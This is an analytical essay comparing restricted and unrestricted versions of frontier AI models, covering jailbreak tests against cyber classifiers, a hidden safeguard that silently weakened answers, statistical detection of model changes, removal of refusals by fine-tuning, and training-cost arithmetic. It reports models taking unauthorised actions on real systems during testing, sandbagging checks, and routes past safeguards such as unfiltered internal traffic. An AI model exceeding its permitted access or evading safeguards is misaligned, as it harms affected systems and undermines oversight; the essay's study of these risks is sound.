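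Anthropic also relied on an expectation when it applied these results to the model it sells, without comparing the two versions directly. It could have partly tested that expectation by giving both versions the same harmless laboratory problems, which neither has much reason to refuse. Similar scores would make the expectation much safer to rely on.

Anthropic ran its automated search for bad behaviour separately on the helpful-only version, even though nobody can buy that version. The search was part of a check for sandbagging, which means doing badly on a test on purpose. Access to the helpful-only version is narrower than for any product because a model that helps with everything would help with a weapon. OpenAI has customers for GPT-5.6-Cyber, which comes close to being helpful-only on one narrow set of requests.

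### What the versions still share

Each of these versions shares a base model with some general model and gets most of its knowledge from that base, so "version" may be a better word than "model". OpenAI uses both words in one announcement, where it presents GPT-5.4-Cyber as a model in its own right and also calls it "a version of GPT‑5.4".

OpenAI's results on skill strongly support this objection. OpenAI trained the May preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive, and did not expect it to outperform GPT-5.5 on every cyber test. A June update was meant to make it more capable as well. According to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026), the updated model scored 85.6 per cent on CyberGym, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known vulnerabilities, while GPT-5.5 scored 81.8 per cent. The cyber model was therefore 3.8 points better on a test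 where the general model was already strong.

Even the analysis of compiled software set GPT-5.4-Cyber apart less than it first seemed to. In April OpenAI presented this as a new capability of that model. By May it listed the same analysis among the tasks that verified defenders could do with ordinary GPT-5.5 once the classifiers were looser. GPT-5.5 may have become good enough without special training, or GPT-5.4 may already have had the skill, and much of what was new in April was permission to use it.

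The newest pair, GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6 Astra, is also close. OpenAI puts both in its top category of cyber risk, Critical, but says the cyber model does better on most cyber tasks. Riley reports that Irregular, an AI security laboratory, found the two broadly comparable except on long, multi-step tasks, where GPT-6 Cyber was stronger. Neither model got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's challenges.

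OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in Linux, the core software of many servers. As Shao notes, that is more than five times as many as in a July study, but the July study used GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous generation's general model. The comparison can't show how much of the increase came from the cyber training, because every model improved quickly that year.

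The objection is right about ability, then, at least for the cyber models, but it is much weaker on willingness. Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber have the same base and the same risk rating, yet Sol complies with 2 per cent of the advanced requests, even without its outer safeguards, and GPT-5.6-Cyber complies with 95 per cent. A company deciding who may use these models would want to know this, just as an employer choosing between two equally skilled locksmiths would want to know that one of them opens any door on request.

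### Three tests of sameness

Much of the disagreement comes from using "same" in different senses. Two versions can have the same weights, behave the same way, or be offered on the same terms, and a pair that matches in one of these respects may differ in another.

| Pair | Same weights? | Same behaviour? | Same terms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable and Mythos | Yes | Largely, until a classifier fires | No: same price, but only vetted customers get Mythos |
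| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-Cyber | No, unless the fine-tuning took the form of an adapter | Not on security work; probably close elsewhere | No: only the highest trusted-access tiers get the cyber model |
| Commercial Claude and Claude Gov | Very probably not | No: Claude Gov refuses less with classified material | No: different customers and a looser usage policy |
| Mythos 5 and its helpful-only version | No | Not on harmful requests; similar abilities expected but not directly compared | No: the helpful-only version is for internal testing |

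Every pair fails the test of terms, so it can't distinguish a retrained model from one with a classifier switched off. The test mostly reflects how a company has organised its customers. OpenAI's developer documentation, *Daybreak Red*, lists a single model ID, "gpt-daybreak-red-latest", for the company's newest cyber model, which in September was GPT-5.6-Cyber. When OpenAI assigns the ID to a successor, a customer's software will keep requesting the same name under the same approval but get different weights. Fable and Mythos, by contrast, are two names for one set of weights.

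The behaviour test is closest to what users care about, but its result depends on what they ask the model. Fable and Mythos have identical weights but differ greatly on browser exploits, while GPT-5.4 and its variant GPT-5.4-Cyber would probably produce similar holiday plans. So on some subjects, two configurations of one model can differ more than a variant differs from its original.

The weights test is crude, because even the smallest update makes a model count as new. It still helps testers decide where to look for differences. If two versions have the same weights, testers need to look only at the surrounding software, but if training has changed the weights, the differences could be anywhere. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to find vulnerabilities and to refuse less, but it scored below Sol in one test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities. OpenAI believes this is because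 it sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports.

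## Whether a restricted version can be trusted when a freer one exists

Anyone who relies on Fable's limits has to trust a restriction that Anthropic switches off for other customers. That includes people who never use Fable but could suffer from a cyberattack. Sceptics doubt the restriction because the dangerous abilities are still in the weights, the developer can easily lift it, customers cannot see which version answers them, and further training can remove a model's refusals.

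### Abilities that stay in the weights

A thief who copied the weights could run them without any classifier, and so would have a freer model than Mythos, which still has some safeguards. In the June system card, Anthropic judged that a highly sophisticated state that tried hard enough might have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It did not think that such states were prioritizing these attempts, or that the risk was higher than for other models on general sale.

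Anthropic protects its models' weights to a security standard it calls ASL-3, and in June it said its protections against a determined state were still under development. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the risk assessment Anthropic published in August, the blogger thezvi complains that the company was still at ASL-3 and that this standard doesn't cover attacks by states.

Selling two versions adds little to the danger of theft, though. A thief could steal the same weights from Anthropic's servers if the company sold only Fable, and could retrain a variant that had been trained to refuse. The August assessment also disclosed Model 2, an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, so there would be a model to steal even if Anthropic sold none. Theft would be much less dangerous only if the model had never learned the dangerous material.

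Offering a freer version gives more people and systems access to it, and some of them will leak that access. According to thezvi, a small number of contractors got an access key for Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, which let them hold unrestricted conversations with it without needing the weights. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low.

Safeguards can also fail when nobody attacks them. In May 2025 Anthropic began releasing models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that until April 2026 these classifiers did not run on chats with contractors. According to thezvi, about 50,000 people took part in those chats, and the classifiers did not run because a label marked the traffic as internal. Anthropic worried most that similar mistakes might exist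 elsewhere. thezvi concludes that someone who claims to have beaten the classifiers may well have used a route they did not cover.

The contractor chats predate Fable, but Fable shares the weakness they exposed, because an outside classifier protects only the traffic the company's software sends through it.

Freer versions have also taken unauthorised actions during testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Testers were deliberately running the models without cyber safeguards, and a mistake in the setup of an outside company's test environment let the models reach the internet. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet, where it took a series of unauthorised actions. Fable's classifiers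 could not have prevented any of these incidents, because they apply only to Fable's users.

### Attacks on Fable 5 before launch

Most people who want Mythos's abilities cannot steal weights, so they will try to get past the classifiers. Anthropic therefore had several groups attack the cyber safeguards before launch. The groups looked for task-specific jailbreaks, which get the model to complete a single forbidden task, and universal jailbreaks, which unlock most or all forbidden tasks and would let an attacker work at scale.

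| Who attacked | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single harmful requests within hours; later, some steps of longer attacks, but no reliable complete attack |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two task-specific ones, on simpler tasks |
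| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | At least ten days | One exploit for a Firefox flaw and some simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | The same classifiers, on a ransomware task | About 20 hours | No jailbreak |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's final safeguards | 30 publicly known jailbreaks | No harmful single request answered |
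| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Short, mostly simple tasks | 5 per cent of tasks completed, against 57 per cent on Opus 4.8 |

In its launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that a bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. The system card shows that the testers were attacking Opus 4.8, behind the same classifier but with a separately trained probe. Most readers of the announcement would assume they were attacking Fable. Anthropic believes the two systems are similar, and they probably are, but a sentence in the announcement could have made clear which model was tested.

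The private bounty did target Fable, but 2,000 submissions can't prove much. If each attempt had a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, 2,000 independent attempts would all fail about one time in seven (0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.135). Participants in both bounties also lacked API access, which ruled out heavily automated attacks.

The UK institute's result is more informative. Its staff got further in about two days than the public did in 1,000 hours, so hours of testing are a poor measure of the strength of safeguards when testers differ so much in skill. Based on the August assessment, thezvi thinks the institute is far better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. But the institute called its findings interim and warned against using the time it had needed to compare Fable's safeguards with others, because it had to adapt its methods to long tasks. It was still improving its attack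 when Fable went on sale.

The unnamed partner's perfect score doesn't contradict this, because the institute developed its own jailbreaks while the partner used public ones, which a developer can prepare for.

Anthropic made the fairly modest claim that its cyber safeguards were extremely difficult but not impossible to break, and it expected them to hold for several days against continuous attack by top experts. It wanted any remaining jailbreak to be so slow and costly that it could detect and stop the attacker before the damage spread. The test results support these claims for complete attacks but not for single answers, which the institute got within hours.

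Testing before launch did not establish that the restricted version could be trusted, since a later bypass prompted the export directive that took both versions offline for part of the summer. In September, Anthropic reported that it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but this does not show that none exists.

### A restriction that is cheap to lift

Even a classifier that nobody can break will not help if the company turns it off. Economists call a commitment credible when whoever made it would lose by breaking it. For example, a shopkeeper who promises never to open on Sundays can easily change the plan, but neighbours have more reason to believe the promise if the shopkeeper has signed a lease that forbids Sunday trading and would have to pay the landlord for breaking it.

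A developer may gain from lifting a restriction, through new revenue, a government's goodwill or fewer complaints. Call that gain *G*. It has to outweigh the technical cost of the change, *T*, and whatever the company would lose in reputation, lawsuits and harm to others, *R*. The restriction is stable as long as

*G* < *T* + *R*.

*T* includes a training run and new tests when a refusal is trained into the weights, but it is close to zero for Fable's classifiers because Anthropic already runs the same weights without them. Fable's restrictions therefore depend almost entirely on *R*. Outsiders can't measure *R*, and it may shrink if a rival releases an equally capable model with fewer limits.

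Published rules can raise *R*, because a company that breaks its own rule looks worse than one that changes its mind. But Anthropic's rules do little to raise it for Fable's cyber safeguards. The company placed Mythos 5 in the lower of the two cyber risk tiers in its framework and wrote that it had "chosen to deploy additional mitigations" anyway. rud.is (2026), a blog that reviewed the August assessment's cybersecurity content, points out that offensive cyber has no threshold in Anthropic's main safety policy. No threshold in that policy therefore obliges Anthropic to keep the cyber classifiers. Offensive cyber also has no chapter or formal rating in the assessment, although rud.is describes it as the biggest single cause of change in the document.

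Similarly, Anthropic added broad new biology classifiers to Fable even though it concluded that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel weapons.

In an earlier review, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi calls this approach "mitigation by vibes". thezvi approves of the decisions so far but would still prefer thresholds that trigger too early, since rules exist to make a company do things it would rather not do when the time comes. In the August commentary, thezvi expects that any leading laboratory would rewrite a threshold if its model crossed it in a seemingly harmless way. thezvi accepts that rules must sometimes be loosened but wants a much higher bar for doing so when a release is pending.

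Anthropic has postponed at least one deadline for its work on preventing the theft of model weights. It had planned to finish the first phase of its "moonshot" security research, which looks for ways to withstand the best-resourced attackers, by 15 May 2026. Ten days before that date, it moved the deadline to 30 September, explaining that it wanted to put the resources into general security improvements first because it expected those to add more safety. That may well have been the better use of people, but it also shows how easily a company can move a deadline that it sets for itself.

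Defenders of classifiers reply that a low *T* also makes restrictions easier to strengthen. When somebody finds a new jailbreak, Anthropic can retrain a classifier and apply it to all traffic, perhaps within days. It promised in June to move quickly if a universal jailbreak became public. Correcting a refusal in the main weights would take longer, could leave the gap open until the next version, and might disturb other behaviour.

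Being able to tighten classifiers quickly is a good reason to use them against attackers. It doesn't answer the worry about the company's own motives, because the company can loosen them just as quickly. Its record under pressure is more relevant, and two cases favour Anthropic. In June, when customers objected furiously to a safeguard on AI research, Anthropic gave up the secrecy but kept the restriction. It also kept its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons despite pressure from the Department of War, although those limits were purely contractual and so about as easy to lift as a restriction can be. Reputation and conviction can evidently keep a restriction in place for a while, but two cases are weak evidence of what the company will do next.

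The September changes are harder to interpret. Anthropic loosened the cyber and biology classifiers on Fable 5.1 and reported far fewer false alarms. Better classifiers would produce that result, but so would weaker ones adopted in response to complaints. To tell which happened, outsiders would need to know how often harmful requests got through before and after the change, measured on the same test.

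The restriction currently makes a measurable difference. When a classifier sends a cyber request to Opus 4.8, the user gets an answer from the less skilled of the two models.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine: share of steps reached | 78 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Attacking open-source programs without hints: targets where the model could at least corrupt memory in a useful way | 32.4 per cent | 18.2 per cent |
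| Reproducing a known flaw from a description | 83.8 per cent | 78.1 per cent |

The fallback greatly reduces an attacker's ability to write exploits but has rather little effect on their ability to reproduce known flaws. Using the Opus scores for Fable is fair when the user makes no effort to hide the task. The figures show that the two names are more than marketing, but no test of today's version can measure whether the company will keep its commitment later.

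### The hidden safeguard of June 2026

Third, the sceptics argue that customers see only text and have to take the company's word for what produced it. When Fable 5 came out on 9 June, Anthropic disclosed a safeguard that gave a specific reason for this worry.

Most of Fable's safeguards notify the user when they intervene, but the one on frontier AI development was meant to work silently. If the software classified someone as building a leading language model, Fable would keep answering, but less effectively. The techniques Anthropic named were changes to the prompt, steering vectors, and fine-tuning methods such as adapters. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

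Researchers found the disclosure, one paragraph in a 319-page system card, within hours. Goldman (2026) reported their reactions for Fortune in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to the best models "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that this "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Anthropic's critics had long made that argument, but Goldman notes that some of the anger now came from safety experts who usually side with the company.

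Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected to the policy itself. He argued that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while weakening it for others who tried to do the same, so the frontier would still advance and Anthropic would gain power over everyone else. Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, joked about a model that turns a little stupid whenever research on Alzheimer's disease involves AI. Anthropic had aimed the safeguard only at frontier model development, so medical research should have been unaffected. But a medical researcher who got a poor answer would have had no way to tell whether the safeguard had caused it.

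Anthropic reversed the policy within 48 hours. Flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, as cyber and biology requests already did. The company explained that users can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until the notice stops appearing. To counter this, the developer has to flag a wider range of requests, including more innocent ones. A hidden safeguard gives users no such feedback, so it can be much narrower. Anthropic had chosen a hidden safeguard so that it could release Fable quickly with few false positives, and it warned that the visible one would produce more of them for a while.

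Making a safeguard visible can increase its false alarms. Suppose the hidden safeguard flagged 300 requests in a million, all correctly, and the visible one has to flag ten times as many to be equally robust. The visible one then flags 3,000 requests, of which at least 2,700, or nine in ten, are harmless.

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* uses the same factor of ten and still prefers the visible version. Users whose requests it wrongly flags know what happened and get an answer from Opus, which is a good model. With a hidden safeguard, anyone who receives an odd answer about machine learning may suspect sabotage, and the review suggests that a tenth or even half of all organisations might worry about something that affects one in a thousand. This seems right. Anthropic had counted the requests that the safeguard would change but overlooked the many more whose answers people would doubt. Trust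 in Anthropic was also already low. Goldman recalls that developers had complained earlier in the year about unannounced changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that they said made it worse.

The review also defends Anthropic on several points. The company has a legitimate interest in stopping rivals from using its product to build competing models, and banning accounts hardly works against the foreign groups it mainly had in mind. Every AI company also suppresses some kinds of answer in ways users don't see, often through training that the company itself doesn't fully understand. That last comparison is only partly convincing, because ordinary training affects all users alike, whereas the hidden safeguard would have given some customers worse help than others under the same product name. According to the review, Ball later thought that Anthropic should have known better but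 had corrected its mistake quickly, and that its other safeguards were crude but basically necessary.

Others wanted more than visibility. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but thought it would be much better to drop this category of refusals. Howard's objection also stands, because Anthropic still reserves for itself a use of the model that it denies to competitors. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, praised the release and said only that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

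The revised system card also discloses that early prototypes of the hidden safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5. Anthropic tracked these failures as a possible sign of distress in the model and found no increase in apparent distress with the version it launched. The failures also matter to customers, because changing a model's internal computation can damage abilities the change wasn't meant to affect. When the change is secret, nobody outside the company can report the damage accurately.

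### What outsiders can test

Critics knew about the hidden safeguard because Anthropic had written it down. Otherwise they would have had to infer it from the model's answers.

Testers usually compare two samples of answers. They send the same set of prompts many times to two services, or to one service on two dates, and measure something about the answers, such as their length or how often the code in them works. Even identical weights give varying answers, so testers have to check whether the two samples differ by more than chance would explain.

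For success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of attempts needed on each side is roughly

*n* ≈ 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

If a weakened model solves 50 per cent of tasks and the full one solves 60 per cent, a tester needs about 385 attempts with each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. For a drop of only five points, the number rises to about 1,530. Tests of this size are affordable, so a company that secretly replaced its model with a much weaker one for everybody would run a real risk of being caught.

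A safeguard that affects three requests in 10,000 is hard to detect by testing. Someone who sent 1,000 typical requests would have only a 26 per cent chance of triggering it at least once (1 − 0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰). With 10,000 requests the chance rises to 95 per cent, but the tester would expect only about three weakened answers and could not pick them out.

A tester who guessed the subject could do much better by sending only tasks about training large models, but would then have trouble finding a baseline for the results. Fable had the safeguard from its first day, so there was no earlier version without it. Opus 4.8 is a weaker model, so its scores would not show how well Fable should do. A vetted customer with access to Mythos could have supplied a baseline if the safeguard was off there.

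Even a clear difference doesn't show what caused it. An adapter could produce it, but so could new weights, a changed system prompt, a retuned classifier or running the model with less precise numbers to save money. Finding no difference also proves little, because the test covers only certain prompts on certain days. A company could even recognise a well-known test and treat it specially.

Outsiders therefore can't confirm through an API that Fable and Mythos have the same weights. Similar answers wouldn't prove it, because slightly different weights could also produce answers that no practical test would tell apart. An auditor inside the company could settle the question by computing a digital fingerprint of each weight file and checking which file the servers load. With visible fallback, customers can count the interventions that Anthropic reports, but they depend on the company to report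 every one.

### Removing refusals by further training

Researchers have repeatedly shown that a modest amount of further training can remove most of a model's refusals, and no published defence reliably prevents this once someone can train the weights. OpenAI's cyber models show how much retraining can change which requests a model will carry out.

Customers of a hosted model can retrain it only if the company offers the service, and the company can inspect the training examples and test the result. It can also keep using its classifiers to check requests, even if the retrained model no longer refuses anything. None of these protections applies to someone who has stolen the weights or who uses a model whose developer has published them.

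## What it costs to train a separate version

Anthropic's Fable and Mythos share one set of weights, so the second product added no training cost. A variant such as GPT-5.4-Cyber needs some training of its own, and how much depends on where it branches off from the general model. The developer pays only once for the training before that point, however many versions it makes, but has to pay for each version's later training separately.

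### Where the versions branch

Let *N* be the number of versions, *P* the cost of pretraining and *Q* the cost of post-training. A developer that trains every version from random starting weights pays

*N* × (*P* + *Q*).

If it pretrains one base model and gives each version its own post-training, it pays

*P* + *N* × *Q*.

Post-training usually has several stages, so the developer can also branch later. If the versions differ only in the last stage, which costs *L*, the total is

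*P* + (*Q* − *L*) + *N* × *L*.

One more version therefore costs *P* + *Q* under the first plan, *Q* under the second and only *L* under the third.

Few leading developers publish what they spend on each stage of training. The Chinese company DeepSeek did so for a large open model in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It counted GPU-hours (one AI chip running for one hour) and assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

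| Stage of DeepSeek-V3 | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Context extension (training on longer texts) | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |

Every version would need the context extension, so it belongs with pretraining, which makes *P* 2,783,000 GPU-hours and *Q* 5,000. Training five models separately would take 5 × 2,788,000, or about 13.9 million, GPU-hours and cost $27.9 million. Training five versions from a shared base would take 2,783,000 + 5 × 5,000, or about 2.81 million, GPU-hours and cost $5.6 million. Once the base is paid for, each further version costs $10,000.

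A developer that pretrained five versions separately would also face the risk of a run going wrong five times. DeepSeek never had to return to an earlier save during this run, but a group at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence did so 40 times in one run because of instability or other faults. The group was pretraining a model with 375 billion weights, the largest of the six open models described in *K2-Horizon* (2026).

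The $10,000 figure underestimates the cost of post-training. DeepSeek transferred reasoning skills to V3 from one of its R1 models, and the 5,000 hours don't appear to include training that R1 model. The published total also leaves out earlier research and trial runs. Even if the true figure were 20 times higher, post-training would have cost less than 4 per cent as much as pretraining.

### How post-training became expensive

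DeepSeek-V3 came near the end of a period when post-training took only a tiny fraction of the computation used for pretraining. An early example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI introduced in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). It had the same architecture as GPT-3 and differed only in its fine-tuning on human data. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that fine-tuning on human demonstrations took about 0.1 per cent as much computation as pretraining, and the stage based on human comparisons about 0.2 per cent.

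Developers then got much more out of post-training with a newer kind of reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers software can check, such as mathematics or programming tasks, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The research group Epoch AI dates the change to about September 2024. According to its *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models until then had used about 100 times as much computation in pretraining as in post-training. With the new methods, tripling the computation used in post-training helped at least as much as tripling it in pretraining.

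Reinforcement learning needs about 10 operations per weight for each token, against about 6 in pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts three steps: the model generates an attempt, a reference copy of the model processes it, and a training step adjusts the weights. By the usual rule of thumb, the first two steps each take about 2 operations per weight for each token, and the third takes about 6.

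*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a post-training budget of more than 10 per cent of the cost of pretraining. xAI's *Grok 4* (July 2025) describes reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. xAI did not publish the GPU-hours, but taken literally, the phrase means that *Q* is about equal to *P*.

Keeping DeepSeek-V3's pretraining cost and changing only the cost of post-training gives the following totals, in millions of GPU-hours.

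| Post-training as a share of pretraining | Five versions trained apart | Five on a shared base | Five that differ only in a 5,000-hour last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 per cent, as for DeepSeek-V3 | 13.9 | 2.81 | 2.81 |
| 10 per cent | 15.3 | 4.17 | 3.08 |
| 100 per cent | 27.8 | 16.7 | 5.59 |

Sharing a base saves 80 per cent of the cost in the first row, but only 40 per cent in the last. When post-training costs as much as pretraining, a version that repeats all the post-training costs as much as pretraining another base model. A developer in that position has good reason to share most of the post-training too, and to split the model into versions only near the end.

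A higher ratio of post-training to pretraining spending doesn't always mean that an extra version costs more. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that needs $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With the new methods, the same post-training could give similar performance on top of only $20 million of pretraining. An extra version costs $2 million in both cases, but the ratio rises from 1 per cent to 10 per cent.

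The highest ratios in 2026 come from Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool and trains its own models for it. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* states that post-training took more computation than pretraining the base model. For Composer 2, Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor didn't mention this at launch. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that the origin came out only after Kimi employees examined the model.

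Cursor's Lee Robinson then explained that about a quarter came from the base model and the rest from Cursor's own training. The Decoder describes this as a quarter of the pretraining, but the post that Digital Applied (2026) quotes refers to a quarter of the compute used for the final model, which makes more sense. On that reading, Cursor used about three times as much compute as was used to train the base model.

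Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) gives Cursor's share as 85 per cent for Composer 2.5, which was released in May 2026 on the same Kimi K2.5 base. If one complete model costs 1 unit, and Cursor repeated all of its own training for each of five versions, the five would cost 0.15 + 5 × 0.85 = 4.4 units. Without a shared base they would cost 5 units, so sharing it would save only 12 per cent.

But Cursor would have no reason to repeat all of the training for each version. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush describes two phases of training. The first continues pretraining on code-heavy data to deepen the model's knowledge of programming, so several versions of a programming model could share that phase.

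The K2-Horizon team, however, still spent most of its computation on pretraining. Its largest model processed about 17 trillion tokens before post-training, and the later fine-tuning on demonstrations used 330 billion, or about 2 per cent as many. That comparison leaves out reinforcement learning, but it suggests that post-training still takes far less computation than pretraining for some new models.

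Developers also reuse a base model from one generation to the next. The research firm SemiAnalysis claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the base model of GPT-4o. If that is right, OpenAI spread the cost of one pretraining run over about 18 months of flagship models, and a restricted version of any of them would not have added to that cost.

### Which stages a developer must repeat

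A developer that wants a model to refuse less needs new examples of requests and answers, and a copy of the weights from a suitable point in training. It doesn't have to teach the model skills such as mathematics again. Developers routinely save copies during training, and the K2-Horizon team published 68 of them for its largest model, from every stage of training.

The developer must then repeat whatever came after that point. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives enough detail to show how much this matters. It describes a model for Indian languages trained in three main steps: continued pretraining of an existing model, supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), and a short run of reinforcement learning. The totals below are sums of the published GPU-hours, including a small final step that compresses the weights.

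| Where a new version branches off | GPU-hours for each extra version | GPU-hours for five versions |
|---|---|---|
| Before continued pretraining | 53,227 | 266,135 |
| Before supervised fine-tuning | 17,976 | 125,131 |
| Before the final reinforcement learning | 771 | 56,311 |

At $2 an hour, one extra version costs about $36,000 if the restriction is taught in the fine-tuning stage and about $1,500 if it is taught in the last run. The refusal data might be a tiny part of the fine-tuning data, but if it comes at the beginning, the developer has to rerun the rest of the stage. Both figures are minimums because the published hours cover only the successful runs.

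Leaving every restriction until the end of training may not be best, because training in one area can damage what the model learned in another, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. A final stage of refusal training could make the model worse at programming, and training it on programming afterward could weaken the refusals.

DeepSeek reduced forgetting in V3.2 by combining reasoning, agent tasks and alignment with human preferences in one stage of reinforcement learning, but this left no separate alignment stage to swap. To make another version, a developer using this method could rerun the combined stage with different alignment data. It could also train the finished model a little further, which is much cheaper, and then check whether any skills had got worse.

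Even the first option would not require repeating all of the post-training. Before the combined stage, DeepSeek trained specialist models in mathematics, programming and several other fields from the same base, and used their answers as training data for the final model. Each specialist required large-scale reinforcement learning, but the same specialists could serve any number of versions. DeepSeek made a second version of V3.2, called Speciale, to study longer reasoning, training it on reasoning data alone, with a weaker penalty for long answers. A developer could branch at the same point to change a restriction.

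With *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) the company replaced the combined stage. The final model now writes its own answers and learns to match the word probabilities of the specialists. Training minimises

*w*₁*D*₁ + *w*₂*D*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*D*ₙ,

where *D*ᵢ measures how far the final model's probabilities are from those of specialist *i*, and *w*ᵢ is the importance of that specialist. In principle, a developer could replace one specialist with another that refuses more or fewer requests, keep all the others, and repeat only this last step. DeepSeek used the method to combine skills, so how well it would transfer a new set of refusals is an open question.

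The K2-Horizon team also trained specialists separately, five of them for its largest model, but merged their weights directly. The merge took a few minutes, but the fine-tuning that followed took 8.6 of the 13.3 days of post-training. Anyone who changed a specialist would have to merge again and either repeat the fine-tuning or accept a model without its corrections. Making the change after fine-tuning would avoid this but bring back the risk of forgetting.

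A developer can also put the alignment training into pretraining itself. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes experiments with adding short reflections to the training text from the start. The reflections make up about 0.55 per cent of the training mixture, so they add very little to the cost of one model. But two versions with different reflections can't share a base, so the developer has to pretrain each one separately.

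The largest model in those experiments has 3 billion weights and took about 6,300 GPU-hours to pretrain. Pretraining five versions with different reflections would take about 31,500. The researchers also tried adding annotated documents in a later stage, which took about 1,900 GPU-hours. Five versions that shared one pretraining run and differed only in this later stage would need at most 6,300 + 5 × 1,900 = 15,800 GPU-hours, and packing the documents more efficiently would reduce that. The same arithmetic applies when a developer filters dangerous material out of the pretraining data for one version and leaves it in for another.

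### Research and the final run

These figures cover only the run that produces the finished model. Companies spend much more on earlier experiments and on models they never release. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how three companies divided their spending between final runs and this other work, using earlier Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI and stock market filings for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai.

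| Company | Spending on research and development compute | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6 per cent | $480 million |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6 per cent | $32 million |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3 per cent | $27 million |

The estimates of final training runs' share of spending have wide margins of error. About 40 per cent of MiniMax's estimated training cost comes from a single video model, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the company's video models lowers its share to about 12 per cent, but that figure is too low because the total still includes research spending on those models. Even so, final runs account for well under half of the spending at all three companies.

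Most research helps every version, so its cost doesn't grow in proportion to the number of versions. Suppose a final run costs 1 unit and the research behind it costs 9, so a single model costs 10 units. Training five models separately then costs 9 + 5 = 14 units, or 40 per cent more. If the five share a base and post-training is half the cost of each final run, the total is 9 + 0.5 + 5 × 0.5 = 12 units. If post-training is very cheap, the total is barely more than 10 units.

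A new version needs some research of its own. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a fully open model, describes running each stage of post-training several times to find good settings, because the theory of post-training, especially reinforcement learning, is less developed than that of pretraining. Post-training the model with 32 billion weights took about nine days, including these repeated runs. Testing the intermediate results used a larger share of the computing time than in pretraining, partly because reasoning models write long answers.

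A developer who adds a safety stage should therefore expect to pay for several attempts. The second version will probably cost less to tune than the first, because the developer can start from settings that already work on the same base model.

For a large laboratory, these amounts are small. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute at about $9 billion for 2025. A $2 million retraining run would be about 0.02 per cent of that. If the versions branch late in training, the cost of training compute can't explain why a company like OpenAI offers only a few, though testing and running each version also cost money.

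### How Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1

A company can change the restrictions on a model it did not make if the original developer has published the weights. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released a modified version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion weights. The original often avoided subjects that are politically sensitive in China or repeated the government's position. Perplexity's *R1 1776* describes further training to remove this censorship. Perplexity paid nothing for R1's pretraining or reinforcement learning, or for the research behind them.

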